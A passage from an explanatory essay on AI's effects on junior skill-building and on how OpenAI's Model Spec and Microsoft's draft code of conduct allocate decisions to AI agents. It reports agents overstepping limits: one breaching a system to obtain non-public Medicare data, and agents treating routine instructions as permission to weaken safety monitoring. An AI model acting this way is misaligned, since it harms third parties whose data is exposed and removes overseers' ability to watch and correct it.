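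The evidence on jobs fits the first step of the loop. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors that found a structural decline in demand for entry-level workers in occupations exposed to AI. Wu puts the relative fall in early-career hiring in these occupations at 16 per cent. That could mean that hiring dropped by 20 per cent in exposed occupations and 5 per cent elsewhere, or that it stayed level in exposed occupations and grew by 19 per cent elsewhere. Higher interest rates or a correction after earlier over-hiring may also have hit exposed occupations harder than others. A fall in hiring also doesn't show that the juniors who do get jobs learn less.

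In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani and colleagues gave Turkish secondary school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than students without one, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without AI. A version that withheld the answers and gave hints designed by teachers largely removed the harm. How people use AI therefore seems to matter as much as whether they use it.

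Experienced people may lose skill too. In a 2025 study led by Krzysztof Budzyń, doctors at four Polish clinics found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4 per cent of colonoscopies done without AI. The drop roughly fits the missing junior loop, because spotting growths is a form of checking. But the study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so the patients or workload may also have changed.

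None of this evidence follows beginners for the ten or fifteen years it takes to become a senior engineer or doctor. A firm could start with a two-year test, giving half of its new programmers some tasks to do without agents and then comparing how many planted faults each group finds. Tomašev and colleagues propose a similar but permanent arrangement. A system would assign juniors tasks just beyond their current ability, and an agent would supply templates at first, then gradually withdraw them. A firm may hesitate to pay for such training because a competitor can hire the people it trains.

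### How OpenAI and Microsoft divide the decisions

AI developers also write rules about which decisions their models may make. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, which it revised in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers who build on its models direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

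Instructions can't cover every situation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that where instructions fall short, models should use good judgement while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. This leaves some of the framing to the model. An agent that follows the rule well might infer, without being told, that a clothes shop wants to sell coats in October.

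OpenAI tries to stop the model from taking this too far. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a user who wants to send an angry email and might regret it. The model can raise that possibility and help the user think, but it should leave the choice to the user, even if it can guess what the user will decide. In the same way, predicting that the owner will move into children's clothes is different from her deciding to do it. But an agent on a long job can't ask about everything. Whenever it acts on a guess about what she wants, it treats its prediction as her decision, at least until she checks the work.

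Microsoft's 37-page draft code of conduct, which is meant to guide its models from 2027, instead aims to keep humans in meaningful control, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, a September 2026 article in THE Journal, reports that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

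The two companies' rules mostly cover different situations. Microsoft's rule applies when an agent reaches a barrier, and OpenAI's applies when the agent's instructions don't cover what to do. In the Medicare case, Microsoft's rule would have required the agent to stop and report that the data were not public. It would not have helped the shop manager, whose agent broke no rule by ranking the coats last. OpenAI's rule might have helped her, and it should also have prevented the Medicare breach, since nobody who asks for research on medical spending wants the agent to break into a system. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's new text also forbids models from getting around restrictions indirectly or by delegating to others.

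An agent that fails the task whenever it meets an obstacle will leave a lot of work undone, and its users may respond by loosening the rules. An agent that relies on inferring intent may infer too much, especially if it is strongly inclined to finish the task. OpenAI reported two cases in October in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. When a barrier protects other people, failing the task seems the better default, because the user can still grant permission later if she has the authority, but a third party can't undo a breach.

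Neither set of rules puts the user fully in charge. OpenAI's boundaries take priority over the shop manager's wishes, which is good when outsiders could be harmed. Mowshowitz notes that users can now override the principle about controlling side effects. A separate rule, which only OpenAI can change, requires models to treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a test. Services Australia was never a user and could not instruct the agent, so its protection depended on limits that OpenAI had set and enforced before the agent began.
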